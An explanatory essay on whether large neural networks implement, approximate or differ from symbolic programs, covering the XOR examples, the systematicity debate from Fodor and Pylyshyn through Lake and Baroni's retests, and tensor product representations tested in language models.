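# Do large neural networks and symbolic programs converge or stay distinct?

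## What is being compared and what it would mean for the two to diverge

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small arithmetic units, and its weights, a long list of numbers, determine what it computes. A symbolic program is an explicit procedure that manipulates discrete symbols according to their form. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have used both to build artificial intelligence and to explain human thought. Symbolic methods dominated from roughly 1965 until the early 1990s, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Neural methods then came back in stages, and the large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are neural networks.

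A neural network that adds numbers or forms plurals correctly may have learned the same rules that a programmer would write down, or it may do something that no readable set of rules captures. Whether large networks and symbolic programs converge depends on which of these is true, and on whether the answer changes as networks grow.

### Rules in a program, numbers in a network

A programmer who wants English plurals might write a rule that adds "es" to nouns ending in s, x, z, ch or sh and "s" to all others. The rule depends only on spelling, so it treats an invented noun such as "brax" exactly as it treats "box". Anyone who reads the rule can predict both results, and can also predict that it will turn "child" into "childs" until someone adds an exception.

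A neural network computes with numeric weights rather than lines of code that a person can read. Its basic part, the unit, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias, which counts here as a weight), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, `relu(z) = max(z, 0)`, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

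Training, rather than a person, sets the weights of a large network. It starts from small random values, runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. For a language model, the examples are running text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, and put the largest models at many trillions of weights. The examples specify only the final output and leave training to determine what the hidden layers compute, and the dispute arises from this freedom.

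Most large language models are transformers, which are networks that also use attention. At each layer, a transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text, and attention updates each token's vector using the vectors for earlier tokens. An earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To update the vector for "it", the network scores every token so far for its relevance to "it", converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and adds up the tokens' vectors in those proportions. "Chicken" and "road" get large shares because "it" could still refer to either. A transformer repeats such steps through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks.

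A conventional program would probably store a pointer here, recording which noun "it" refers to. Attention instead blends information from several positions, but one position's share can come close to 1, and then the blend behaves much like a pointer. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) stresses this resemblance, since information at one position directs the network to another, as when a program looks up an address in memory. Whether a transformer works like a program therefore depends on its weights as well as its architecture.

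### A network small enough to check by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A program can compute it with a single comparison, `a != b`, which means "a is not equal to b". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single unit of the kind used in early neural networks cannot compute XOR. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in another draft of their textbook, explain that such a unit can only divide the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1).

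A hidden layer with two units removes the obstacle. In *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville give this solution:

`relu(a+b) - 2*relu(a+b-1)`

One hidden unit adds the inputs. The other adds them and subtracts 1. The output is the first activation minus twice the second.

| a | b | relu(a+b) | relu(a+b-1) | Network | a != b |
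|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |

If 1 means true and 0 means false, the network and the program agree on all four pairs of binary inputs, but they disagree at (0.5, 0.5). The network's output depends only on the sum of its inputs. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2. Since 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1, the network outputs 1. The program checks whether the two inputs are identical and returns false because they are.

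Other weights solve the same problem differently. The network `relu(a-b) + relu(b-a)` also has two hidden units and gets the four training pairs right, so those examples can't distinguish it from the first network. But it computes the distance between the inputs, so at (0.5, 0.5) it gives 0, which agrees with the program. At (0.5, 0.6), however, it gives 0.1, while the program gives "true". Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note that gradient descent could reach various solutions to XOR, depending on the starting weights, and that in practice it usually would not find whole numbers as clean as theirs.

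### Same outputs, same steps, or a program one can read

"Diverge functionally" can mean three different things here, and arguments about networks and programs often slide from one to another.

In the plainest sense, the comparison is between outputs. Two systems are input-output equivalent when they give the same output for every input in a stated range. The summing network and `a != b` are equivalent over the four binary pairs but not over all numbers between 0 and 1. The disagreement is harmless for XOR, which has no correct answer at inputs such as (0.5, 0.5). But language models constantly meet inputs outside their training data that do have correct answers, such as a sum with more digits than any in the training text. It is also impossible to check every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different sequences of just ten tokens. Tests therefore cover only a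 sample, and two systems that agree throughout the sample may still differ on unfamiliar inputs.

Even full agreement on outputs would leave open whether the systems take the same steps. The vision scientist David Marr gave the usual vocabulary for this. Griffiths and colleagues introduce it with his example of bird flight: one can explain why birds can fly at all, by way of aerodynamics and lift, or how they do it, by way of feathers, muscles and bones. For systems that process information Marr distinguished three levels:

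- the problem that the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like (his "computational" level);
- the algorithm, meaning the representations and the steps that reach the solution;
- the physical realization of those steps, in neurons or in silicon.

The XOR problem is to tell whether two bits differ. Comparing the bits, adding them and measuring the distance between them are three algorithms for solving it, and each can run on a laptop or on paper. Much of the disagreement about neural networks is over whether their units and weights are part of the algorithm or only its physical realization. If they only physically realize a symbolic algorithm, then that algorithm explains the network's behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues instead propose that symbol systems characterize the problem and that the network's own non-symbolic processes are the algorithm.

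Whether two systems take the same steps depends on how finely one describes the steps. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, one that subtracts repeatedly and one that takes the remainder after division. For 48 and 18, both give 6, after five subtractions or three remainders. Every program that carries out the subtracting version also carries out the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. But a program that carries out the remainder version may find remainders some other way, so "takes the same steps as" is not a symmetrical relation. Coarser descriptions fit more systems than finer ones. In the coarsest description, `a != b` is a single step from inputs to answer, and both XOR networks carry it out on the binary pairs.

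A system implements another when it carries out the other's steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains this in terms of cause and effect. There must be a translation from the states of the detailed system to the states of the simpler one, such that changing the detailed system has the same effect, after translation, as making the matching change to the simpler one. One of the paper's examples contains the hidden units `relu(a-b)` and `relu(b-a)` from the distance network above. Together, the two units represent a single symbolic value, "a equals b", which is true whenever their activations are equal. A later hidden layer in the same network corresponds to nothing in the symbolic description, so the translation skips it.

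The tampering is a causal intervention. Researchers run the network, overwrite an activation partway through, let the computation finish, and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. We can illustrate this with two guesses about how the summing network works.

1. Count the ones, check whether both inputs are 1, and if so subtract 2.
2. Check whether at least one input is 1 and score 1 if so, check whether both are, and if so subtract 1.

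Both guesses give the right answer on all four binary pairs, so these outputs cannot distinguish them. We can test them by feeding in (1,1) and forcing the hidden unit that detects "both" from 1 down to 0, its activation on the input (0,1). With its own "both" check switched off, the counting program predicts an output of 2, while the at-least-one program predicts 1. The network outputs 2, which rules out the at-least-one program but not the counting program.

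It survives, at least if one takes the numbers at face value. A researcher who reads any output of 1 or more as "true" would pass both guesses. The choice of which translations to allow therefore affects the result, and anyone who formally tests for implementation has to make it. The method is now routine in mechanistic interpretability, the research into the computations inside trained networks. *Parasite Features* (2026), for instance, sets up the network and the hypothesized algorithm as two causal models in this way.

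Any neural network that runs on a computer is already a program. Geiger and colleagues list neural networks next to Python programs and Turing machines as examples of computational models. Jurafsky and Martin write the forward computation of a simple layered network as a loop with two instructions. The first multiplies the incoming activations by the layer's weights and adds the biases, and the second applies the fixed function. A transformer needs a somewhat longer loop. The rest of the program is the table of weights, which has 405 billion entries for Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody in the dispute doubts that some program matches a given network exactly, since the network's own code does, so the remaining question is the program's length.

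People disagree about whether there is a program a person could read, with steps that concern nouns or digits rather than billions of anonymous numbers, and whether it follows the network's own steps and keeps matching it on unfamiliar inputs. For XOR, the comparison `a != b` is such a program. It replaces nine weights but makes a wrong prediction at (0.5, 0.5). The exact formula is also readable, but only because the network is tiny. In a large network, the exact description is as long as the weights, and a shorter one will usually be less faithful, meaning it matches what the network does less closely. How much less is an empirical question.

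### Three views

The dispute is older than language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory holds that the mind is something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language, and connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with neural networks, emerged as a possible alternative. People have disagreed from the start about how much of an alternative it is, and their answers fall into three groups.

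On the implementation view, a network that masters language or reasoning does so because its units carry out a symbol system, much as transistors carry out a program. Sharkey and Sharkey's *Connectionism* calls research that tries to show how "implementational connectionism". On the approximation view, a network's internal states come close to symbolic structures, so rules describe it well but never exactly. On the difference view, networks work differently from symbol systems, and rules only summarize their behaviour from outside. This view fits the ambition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* ascribes to the movement in its heyday, which was to replace formal rules and sentence-like representations in explaining thought.

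Griffiths and colleagues describe a similar range, from networks that simply implement traditional symbol systems to networks so unlike them that the theory should no longer include symbols. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, and say that finding out where will take philosophical work as well as better tools, because researchers need to agree on when one type of system implements another.

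## The view that a successful network must implement a symbol system

The best-known case for the implementation view is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. The paper attacks connectionism as a theory of the human mind, but its argument applies to any network that handles language as people do. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such a network could succeed only by implementing a symbol system.

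### From systematic thought to symbols

Any native speaker of English who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. If people learned English by memorizing a phrase book, they could know one of these sentences without the other. People can learn vocabulary piecemeal like this, and many know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer", but they don't learn grammar that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought is systematic too, even in most animals. They would be surprised by an animal that could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

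Older arguments for mental symbols started from productivity, the ability in principle to understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could deny that anyone has this ability, because memory is finite. Systematicity is a more modest premise and harder to deny.

A symbol system easily explains why a speaker who can represent "John loves the girl" can also represent "the girl loves John". If the speaker has separate symbols for John, for loving and for the girl, and a grammar that allows any noun phrase on either side of the verb, then both sentences use the same parts and follow the same rule. Similarly, the rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" depends only on the form of the expression, so it applies whatever P and Q stand for.

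In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit or one pattern of activations stands for a whole proposition. The unit labelled "P and Q" does not contain the unit labelled "P". Whether the network infers one from the other depends only on the connections between them, which a researcher can choose freely. A researcher can easily build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". People don't seem to have gaps like this, and connectionist theory doesn't explain why.

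Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a connectionist who promises to build only networks without gaps is restating the fact to be explained. A theory must also name a mechanism that prevents the gaps, and the only one they knew of was a symbol system. They did not object to building that system out of units and weights, which would then be only its physical realization, like the circuits of a computer running an ordinary program.

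This is an inference to the best available explanation of systematic thought, not a proof, so finding another mechanism that could produce such thought would undo it. The view also risks being unfalsifiable. If a network fails a test of systematicity, proponents can say that networks lack structured representations, and if it passes, they can say that it must have implemented a symbol system. The claim is testable only if researchers check for a symbol system separately from test performance, for example with causal interventions like the one on the XOR network.

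### Why a complete list explains nothing

Fodor and Pylyshyn object that connectionist theory treats a mind's representations as a list. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate the problem with a language of just four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where a and b are names and R is a relation such as "sees". A speaker could store the four sentences as unanalysed wholes, which is probably the most efficient method for such a small language. The speaker's behaviour would then be perfectly systematic.

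But suppose every speaker turns out to have all four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb). A list doesn't explain this, because it could just as well contain aRb without bRa. In fact, a list could hold any of the 15 possible combinations of one or more of the four sentences. The rule "a name, then R, then a name" allows only three of these combinations: aRa for someone who knows only the name a, bRb for someone who knows only b, and all four sentences for someone who knows both. So the rule explains why nobody has exactly three sentences.

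Behaviour can still provide evidence about which kind of system a speaker has, if the language can grow. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, describe a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed. His imaginary language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorized 100 separate meanings. They agree on every sentence. If both then learn a sentence with a new name, "Fz", the first speaker can immediately understand "Gz" and "Hz", but the second has only memorized one more meaning. Most experiments on systematicity in networks likewise introduce something new in one setting and test it in others.

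### Rules over variables

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus ran an especially simple experiment of this kind. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he considers the use of variables, placeholders that any value can fill, to be the essence of a symbolic rule. For example, the rule `f(x) = x` returns any value it is given, including values it has never been given before.

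Marcus asked people to consider four examples in which the output equals the input: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. When he asked what output goes with 1111, they answered 1111. He then built a small network with a separate input unit and output unit for each digit, and trained it only on numbers that end in 0. When given 1111, it generally returned 1110.

The cause lies in the way gradient descent changes the weights. For a weight that leaves an input unit, the change is

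`change = learning rate × error signal × activation of the input unit`

The last input unit was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of it never changed. The weights leading into the last output unit depend on that unit's own error, and its correct answer was always 0. What the network learned about copying the first three digits therefore could not affect the fourth. Marcus stresses that the network's inference is statistically sound, since a final 1 had a probability of zero in the training data, but people draw a different inference.

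Lack of training on the last digit does not fully explain the failure. Marcus trained another network with an extra input unit that signalled whether to copy a number or invert it by swapping every 0 and 1. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, including those that end in 1, but to copy only numbers that end in 0. It still failed to copy 1111.

Other networks do generalize the rule. If a single unit represents the whole number by its activation, and a single weight connects it to the output, training can only adjust that weight. Once the weight equals 1, the network copies every number. Marcus argues that such a network implements a rule over variables rather than replacing it. But this design prevents the network from ever learning arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers.

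So his result concerns particular combinations of encoding and training, not networks in general. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize* (2016) makes the result more rigorous, showing that certain learning algorithms cannot extend a rule such as "both parts are identical" to new inputs unless they train on nearly all possible inputs. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) also attributes success or failure to the input encoding and the training procedure. Transformers remove part of this obstacle by applying the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying at one position can carry over to another. But each token in the vocabulary still has its own vector, and a transformer learns nothing about the meaning of a token that never appears in training.

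### A transformer that practised on 100,000 grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer and changed what it practised. Their task uses invented words that stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. These are some of the examples that a learner might see:

| Words | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
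| fep | red |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |

"Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" places one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" reverses the order of the phrases around it. "Gazzer" appears only by itself, like the new name in Evans's test. The learner then has to interpret combinations such as "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and the part after it gives three yellows. Swapping the two parts gives yellow, yellow, yellow, green, red, green.

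Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and answered ten new queries. Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the rules required an answer longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word into one circle, as if words for operations, such as "wif", also stood for colours.

The transformer had about 1.4 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. "Dax" might mean yellow in one episode and be an operation in the next, so the network could not store a fixed meaning for it in the weights and had to work out the meaning from the examples in its input. They then tested the network on a grammar held back from training, without changing its weights. Because they wanted it to imitate people, they also trained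 the main version on human-like mistakes for about a fifth of the queries.

When the networks gave their most probable answers, the best of ten training runs got every test query right and the average run scored 92.9%. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers according to the best network's probabilities, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. A transformer with the same architecture that trained only on the 14 study examples got no queries right in any of ten runs, so the difference came from practice on many grammars, not from the architecture alone. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar contrast between networks that pick up rules from examples in the input and networks that must store them through ordinary training.

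Lake and Baroni say in their abstract that they successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. On SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions, their method cut the error rate for combinations with a newly introduced verb from 99% to 0.2%. But it failed on every item that required longer outputs than those in training. They conclude that this kind of practice helps with new tasks that resemble the practised ones, but does not by itself let a standard network go beyond them.

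### The retests

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how new the test grammars were in the 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni had kept apart from training. Ignoring which word had which meaning, they found that 179 used a combination of operations that also occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorized patterns of operations and merely looked up the new labels. It also did badly on some episodes, with success rates of 41%, 52% and 54% on the worst three. In the worst one, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". Its average on the validation episodes was much higher, at about 95% according to Lake and Baroni.

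Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network more widely. They used the version trained only on correct answers, so its errors could not have come from imitating people. They sorted its failures into three levels.

At the first level, which concerns different sentences in one grammar, the network interprets one string correctly and fails on a minor variation of it. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original study examples, generated 100 new query strings and tested the network on each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 strings, under some for 24 and under none for 25.

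They closely examined one string, which in the vocabulary above would be "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The correct answer is three greens followed by yellow, green, yellow. The network gave this answer for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46%. At Lake's suggestion, they also shuffled the order of the study examples, which raised the figure to 64%. They report higher figures, "at most" 70% and 86%, because they also count answers that fit a second way of grouping the words.

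Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with the nearly identical "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which the network gets right. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the correct answer to that string is six green circles, so a network would get it right even if it put the phrases in the wrong order. Some of the 25 strings that the network always got wrong may also be ambiguous, since Lake and Baroni chose study examples that determine the grouping for their own queries but not for every possible string.

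Ambiguity cannot explain the failures at the second level, where the grammar stays the same and only the arbitrary pairing of words and colours changes. With the study examples in their original order, accuracy on the same string was 62% when the word that had appeared only by itself meant green, and 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the examples narrowed the gap, but scores still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red. A program that treats colours as values of a variable would score the same for all of them. This is the clearest evidence that the network does not carry out the rules that Lake and Baroni used to define the task.

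The third level concerns rules that differ slightly from those in training. The training grammars contained operations that produce between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with "repeat n times" and found that the network could not learn the rule for nine repetitions. The unfamiliar length might explain that failure, but the network also failed when n was 1, which is the identity function that Marcus's network failed on. For n outside the range from two to eight, the network failed even to reproduce an answer that was in the study examples.

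They then trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One network, trained on rules shorter and longer than four but none of length four, could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. Lake and Baroni's supplement reports a seemingly conflicting result, in which the network learned 26 unfamiliar rules with over 99% accuracy, but all 26 had a familiar length of eight and differed from the training rules only in how they arranged their inputs. Both findings are consistent with a network that can handle little beyond new arrangements of a kind it has practised.

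### Showing systematicity and explaining it

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score on Lake and Baroni's behavioural tests would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge, which was to explain why minds that can represent aRb can always represent bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. *Explainability Through Systematicity* also emphasizes that the challenge includes theoretical arguments about what thought must be made of, as well as a prediction that networks will struggle.

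The demand is partly practical, because tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs. The original ten queries gave no sign that the network would fail to repeat a circle once, but knowing how it processed "wif" might have revealed the problem.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know how nature produces only systematic minds, and learning is a possible answer, though not the kind they preferred. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may get better at combining words through practice, much as the network did. This would explain systematicity by the learner's history instead of the form of its representations. Woydt and colleagues point out that a single systematic network would not trouble Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could call it an implementation of a symbol system, but a general training method that reliably produced such networks would count against them.

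The evidence falls short on reliability. Some of Lake and Baroni's training runs failed, and even the network they considered most systematic had the gaps that Goodale and Mascarenhas found. Practice on many grammars explains why a network becomes largely systematic within a certain range, but not why minds with gaps are never found. The experiments also don't show what happens inside the network when it succeeds, so they can't settle whether it has separate internal states for "gazzer" and "wif" that it combines by rule.

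### Imperfect people and contrived grammars

People may not meet the standard either. Participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment missed the prescribed answer about a fifth of the time, even though the study examples stayed on the screen. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, add that people let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgments of logical validity, as language models do. They argue that a network making human-like errors may describe human thinking more precisely than a purely symbolic model.

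Fodor and Pylyshyn's defence separates competence, what a person knows, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory impair performance. The same person does better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the knowledge was there all along. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that this defence does not help the network, because they tested the version that was supposed to represent competence. Its failures also look different from human ones. People tended to read an operation as a colour or to keep the circles in the order of the words, while the network's accuracy depended on which colour was new.

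But the comparison is incomplete because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new strings. They expect that anyone who had seen things repeated three and five times would understand four repetitions, and they are very probably right, but people might do worse on the longer combinations. Their retest also doesn't show how networks thousands of times larger, trained on far more varied data, would perform.

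Another reply is that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar that allows only a before R and only b after it is fully symbolic, but it produces aRb and not bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but say that symbol systems are systematic "by default". That grammar needs an extra distinction between names that can come first and names that can come second, and a theorist would have to justify the added complexity.

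That is reasonable, but it makes the requirement easier to meet. Fodor and Pylyshyn faulted networks for merely permitting systematicity, but symbol systems also merely permit it unless one adds a preference for simple grammars. A connectionist may then add a similar preference and look for networks in which systematic behaviour is simpler to produce than behaviour with gaps. Marcus's one-weight network already meets this condition for copying numbers. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity needs explaining. He proposed to meet the condition for whole sentences by using vectors that have something like constituents, and denied that the result would be just another implementation of a symbol system.

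## The view that networks approximate symbol structures without quite reaching them

A program completely and exactly describes what a computer running it does at the program's own level, so nobody has to inspect the voltages to find out what a line of code will do. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, reserved the term "implementation" for this strict relation and argued that the relation between networks and symbols is looser. He compared it to the relation between quantum physics and Newton's mechanics. Newton's laws are indispensable and very accurate for everyday objects, but those objects don't strictly obey them, and quantum physics explains where the laws hold and how closely. On this view, symbolic rules describe much of what a network does, but a complete description requires the equations for its units and weights.

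### Rules that hold exactly only in a limit

Smolensky restricted the claim to what he called intuition, which included perception, fluent speech and nearly every other practised skill. He accepted that a symbolic program describes people well when they consciously follow instructions.

One of his examples is a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some of its units record whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Other units each stand for one combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow. The connections between the two groups are soft constraints. Each one pushes the network towards an allowed combination, but other connections can outweigh it. The units keep adjusting to each other until the network settles on an answer.

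If the question has a definite answer and the network has unlimited time to settle, it provably reaches that answer. It then behaves as if it contained Ohm's law as a written rule, although the law is spread over many units. With less time, it makes mistakes more often. If the question contains contradictory information, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible, whereas a simple logical program might deduce anything. The rules of circuit theory therefore describe the network's competence, and the soft constraints describe its performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn also separate competence from performance, but they take competence to be a symbol system that the mind really contains, while Smolensky takes it to be what the network's behaviour approaches under ideal conditions.

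In physics, such ideal conditions are limits, in which some quantity becomes extremely large or small. Smolensky listed several for networks: the number of units, the strength of the connections, or the time for settling or learning grows without bound, or the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero. His position became known as "limitivist". Nearly four decades later, he returned to it as a co-author of *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of the idea so far. Without committing to any of them, the paper lists several candidate limits: unlimited training, network size and numerical precision; zero noise; and soft choices that harden into all-or-nothing ones, as when one position's share of attention approaches 1.

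This leaves the theory incomplete, because the possible limits lead to different predictions. If the limit is size, larger networks should behave more like programs. If it is noise or precision, a small network might already be nearly exact and a huge one no closer. Until someone specifies the limit, the view is compatible with almost any difference between a network and its symbolic description.

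The philosopher Robert Van Gulick raised another objection in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article. He doubted that an exact and complete description of the mind exists at any level, since brain tissue probably fits a network model only approximately too. If so, the inexactness of symbolic descriptions is no reason to prefer networks. The objection is weaker for artificial networks, because their weights give an exact description. But it is still unclear whether the approximate symbolic description or the exact numerical one explains more.

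### A structure stored as a sum

To approximate a symbol structure, a network needs a way to store it in a vector. Adding up the vectors for the parts is not enough, because the sum doesn't record their order. If the letter A has the vector (1, 2) and B has (3, 1), AB and BA both get the vector (4, 3).

Smolensky's solution was the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, here the letters, each in a role, here its position. Roles have vectors too. Let the first position be (1, 1) and the second (1, -1). To bind a letter to a position, one multiplies every number in the letter's vector by every number in the position's vector, which gives a small grid. The grids for all the letters are then added together:

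```
A in first      B in second      A then B
 1   1           3  -3            4  -2
 2   2     +     1  -1     =      3   1

B in first      A in second      B then A
 3   3           1  -1            4   2
 1   1     +     2  -2     =      3  -1
```

The two orders now have different encodings. Neither grid visibly contains A or B, but a calculation called unbinding recovers them. The average of each row gives the first letter. For "A then B", the averages are 1 and 2, which is the vector for A. For "B then A", they are 3 and 1, which is the vector for B. This works because the second letter adds a number and its negative to each row, and these cancel out. Half the difference between the two numbers in each row gives the second letter.

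The calculation also shows how such a structure can be approximate. If noise raises the 4 in "A then B" to 4.4, the averages become 1.2 and 2, which is still much closer to A than to B. If there is no noise but the vector for the second position is (1, -0.8), B no longer cancels completely and the averages become 1.3 and 2.1. Weighting the columns differently would remove this interference, because exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

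The general formula is

`E = W(sum of f_i ⊗ r_i) + b`

Here `f_i` is the vector for a filler, `r_i` is the vector for its role, and `⊗` is the multiplication that produces a grid. The matrix `W` turns the summed grid into a vector of the length the network uses, and may also stretch and rotate it. The constant vector `b` shifts that vector. The final numbers look meaningless to a person, but a later layer of a network may easily undo these changes.

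Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that a unit for "P and Q" does not contain the unit for "P". In a tensor product representation, the vector for a whole structure is the sum of the vectors for its parts. For example, if positions are counted from the left, the encoding of the list QMZ, minus that of QS, plus that of VS, must equal the encoding of VMZ. An arbitrary function from lists to vectors would not obey this equation, so a network's vectors could easily fail to fit it.

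### Replacing a network's vectors with the formula

Smolensky designed these representations by hand. Researchers use a method called DISCOVER to test whether trained networks develop them without being designed to. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. McCoy and colleagues extended it to other small networks and to large language models.

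Their running example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning QMZ into ZMQ. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, has to write the answer from that vector alone. DISCOVER then works as follows:

1. The researchers guess what the fillers and roles are, for instance letters and their positions counted from the left.
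2. Gradient descent finds filler vectors, role vectors, `W` and `b` that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
3. For new lists, the researchers discard the encoder's vector, give the decoder the formula's vector instead, and count how often the whole answer is correct.

With positions counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten trained copies of the network. Counting only from the right worked almost as well, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists, but counting only from the left worked badly. The right-only and left-only versions of the formula have the same number of adjustable parameters, so flexibility alone does not explain the good fit.

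McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four kinds of network, including two kinds of transformer, and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. Counting from both ends gave an average accuracy of 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task, and above 99% in the others. A scheme that identified each letter's role by its two neighbours did worse in all twelve, although it had 729 roles instead of 21.

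The method can also fail. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, a formula without positions fitted fairly well. But for the ordinary transformer, the best scheme they tried reached only 87.1%. Either the transformer's vectors follow the formula only loosely, or nobody has found the right roles.

A good fit shows that the formula's vector contains everything the decoder needs, but not that the network makes every distinction in the formula. The both-ends formula would perfectly fit a network that only counted from the left, because the fit could give no weight to the other half of each role. The matrix `W` makes the formula even more flexible. All the major schemes for storing symbol structures in vectors are special cases of this formula, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses.

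### From letters to language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, because each layer has a separate vector for every token. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector would summarize the sentence before it, since it is the first token that can draw on all the words. They tested GPT-2-XL and six newer models from families such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama. For each model, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, then gave this decoder the formula's vector instead.

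For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula worked perfectly with the roles of subject, verb and object. For longer sentences with several clauses, word positions counted from both ends worked much better than grammatical roles. This held even when the researchers retrained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop therefore seems to store something closer to an ordered list of words than to a linguist's tree of phrases.

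These results show that the information is present in a symbol-like form, but not that the language models use it, because the decoder is a separate network. The next experiment removed this weakness. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out expressions such as 7 + -6 * 3 |
| Syllogisms | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises |
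| Code | Predict what a short Python function returns for a list |
| Passive | Turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense | Put a past-tense sentence into the present |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question |

For the part of the input that varied, they replaced the model's vectors with the formula's for every token at all 25 layers, then had the model write its answer from them. They kept the model's own vectors for the instructions because these were identical in every trial.

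The best roles were specific to each task, such as "second element of the list y" in the code task. The formula also had to treat each token's vector as a record of that token and all the tokens before it. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

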